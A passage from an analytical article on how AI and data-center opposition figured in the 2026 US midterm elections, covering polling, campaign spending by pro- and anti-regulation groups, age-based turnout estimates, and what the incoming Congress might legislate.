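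The exit polls have a similar problem. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and concludes that this opposition benefited the party. But most opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centers had changed nobody's vote. Suppose that 40% of voters were Democrats, 35% Republicans and 25% independents, which fits CBS's overall figure of 76% opposed. If 95% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 5% of Republicans voted Democratic regardless of their views on data centers, then 60% of opponents would have voted Democratic, compared with 37% of everyone else.

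Questions about the candidates provide better evidence. Politico found in October that Americans were more likely to oppose than to support candidates who favored building data centers, reversing the January result. Over the same period, the share who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% to 50%. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power said that a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). That is much larger than any Democratic lead on AI in the polls above, but Climate Power opposes data center expansion on climate grounds and chose to publicize the result.

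Ohio's Senate race is the most plausible case of data centers changing a result. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Turning a tie into a five-point lead would take 2.5% of voters switching from Husted to Brown. If data centers influenced a third of Ohio voters, as in TrueDot.ai's more cautious national figure, about one in 13 of those voters would have had to switch. That is possible, but the economy and Trump's unpopularity could have produced the same margin.

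Fear of AI itself seems less likely to have moved votes between the parties. In September, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argued in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump's opposition to a slowdown would hurt him politically. They cited a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, called that outcome "almost certain".

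Opinion of AI also improved shortly before the election. Navigator Research found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Favorable views rose more than average among Republicans (from 47% to 54%) and men aged 55 and older (from 41% to 52%). If this continues, AI could become a bigger problem for Democrats who want strict limits.

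### Did campaign groups change any races?

Groups backed by the AI industry spent heavily but won little. The largest, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

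Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested.

The group's most expensive success was in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who supported AI regulation. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also gave $200,000 in support to Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Hashim, the only competitive race it entered in the general election was in South Carolina, where its candidate, Graham, lost.

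Groups that want safety rules had a better year. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws in California. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Hashim writes that the safety groups "won big" in November. Chow (2026) similarly writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favoring faster development struggled to turn money into victories.

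It is hard to tell how much of this success came from their message. Any group that mostly supported Democrats would have had a good record in November, and one defeat in South Carolina is weak evidence that industry money failed. The results could still affect Congress, because members may now be less afraid of an expensive campaign against them.

### What is the age gap worth at the polls?

The age divide is probably worth very few votes to either party, because young adults vote much less often than older ones. The Census Bureau has not yet published turnout by age for 2026. Its survey after the 2022 midterms found that about two-thirds of citizens 65 and older had voted, compared with fewer than a third of those aged 18 to 24.

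As a rough calculation, suppose turnout was 30% among adults under 30, 50% among those aged 30 to 59 and 65% among those 60 and older. Given the age shares in AP-NORC's July poll, the oldest group would cast about 3.5 times as many votes as the youngest. If 70% of the youngest group and 60% of the oldest say "too fast", as AP-NORC found, and an estimated 65% of people in between do, that share would be only about 1 point lower among voters than among all adults.

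Voters differ by age much more on which party they trust on AI than on the pace of AI. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led Republicans on AI by 32 points among voters aged 18 to 29 but trailed by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64. If the younger group casts about 12% of votes and the older group about a third, the younger group adds nearly 4 points to the Democrats' overall lead and the older group subtracts 5.

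Part of the 32-point lead is ordinary party support. Adults under 30 are 16 points more Democratic than Republican in Pew's figures. The rest could come from AI or from young people's general dissatisfaction with Trump, since Democrats led on every other issue in the same poll.

Democrats might gain more if worry about AI persuaded more young people to vote. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said in Newsweek's webinar that younger union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just beginning. But even if this worry had raised turnout among under-30s from 30% to 35%, and the extra voters had favored Democrats by 32 points, the party's national lead would have grown by only about half a point.

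A party that wants to limit AI has more votes to gain among older adults than among young adults. Older adults vote more often, and in most polls other than AP-NORC's they are at least as likely as young adults to say AI is moving too fast.

### Where do politicians in each party stand?

Leaders within each party disagree about how far to restrict AI. Trump is the most prominent Republican in favor of rapid development. Days after AI executives called for a slowdown, he said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

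Other Republicans want limits on the most advanced systems. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate advanced AI. John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, has reportedly been working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and advertised the lawsuit in his campaign.

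The Democrats disagree about whether to stop development or regulate it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, describe the main proposals before the election:

| Politicians | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligent AI |
| Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | Create a federal agency to set standards, with an emergency switch to shut models down |
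| Maria Cantwell | Have the government and independent experts oversee advanced models constantly |
| Lori Trahan | Make AI companies liable for harm |
| Ruben Gallego | Create public service jobs for people who lose work to AI |

Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, also wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder measures, such as agreements that make data centers benefit the surrounding community. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe two more groups, one that wants to start with popular measures such as disclosure rules and one that supports independent audits of advanced models. A Democratic insider told them that there is no plan.

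Data centers divide the parties in Congress more clearly than AI policy does. On Newsweek's five-point scale, Republican and Democratic members had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Many Republican members therefore disagree with their voters, most of whom oppose a data center in their community.

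Mamo noted that both Abbott and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so the shift doesn't seem to have decided either race.

### What could the new Congress do?

Democrats can investigate AI companies and the Trump administration without Republican help once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports to China, military uses of AI, and how companies test their models. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster also expects AI and data centers to be prominent in investigations by several committees. The plans have kept growing since the election. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) includes a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker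 of the House, to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so with 55 seats Democrats would need five Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favor.

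Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it will include mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. In his view, Trump may become more willing to sign such a bill because he hates losing, and AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

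That forecast seems optimistic. Trump rejected a slowdown in September when his party was already behind in the polls, and the Democrats have not settled on a bill. A large majority also gives each Democratic faction less reason to compromise with Republicans, although the Senate still requires compromise.

The main dispute is over preemption, the use of a federal law to override state AI laws. Beyer and Jacobs oppose the FRONTIER Act because it includes preemption. Cantwell, who was in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won, left it out of her proposal. Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI regulation, says there will be no compromise unless she accepts some form of preemption. Republicans could demand preemption in exchange for their votes, and many Democrats would rather have no federal law than give up the state ones.

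A power to shut down dangerous models is one of the likelier areas of agreement. Guthrie, Moran, Beyer and Jacobs have all supported some version of it, and large majorities of both parties' voters favored an "off switch" in AIPI's June poll. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has much less chance of reaching 60 votes. A national halt to data center construction also looks unlikely, but governors could restrict construction without Congress, and investors already expect some of them to. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.
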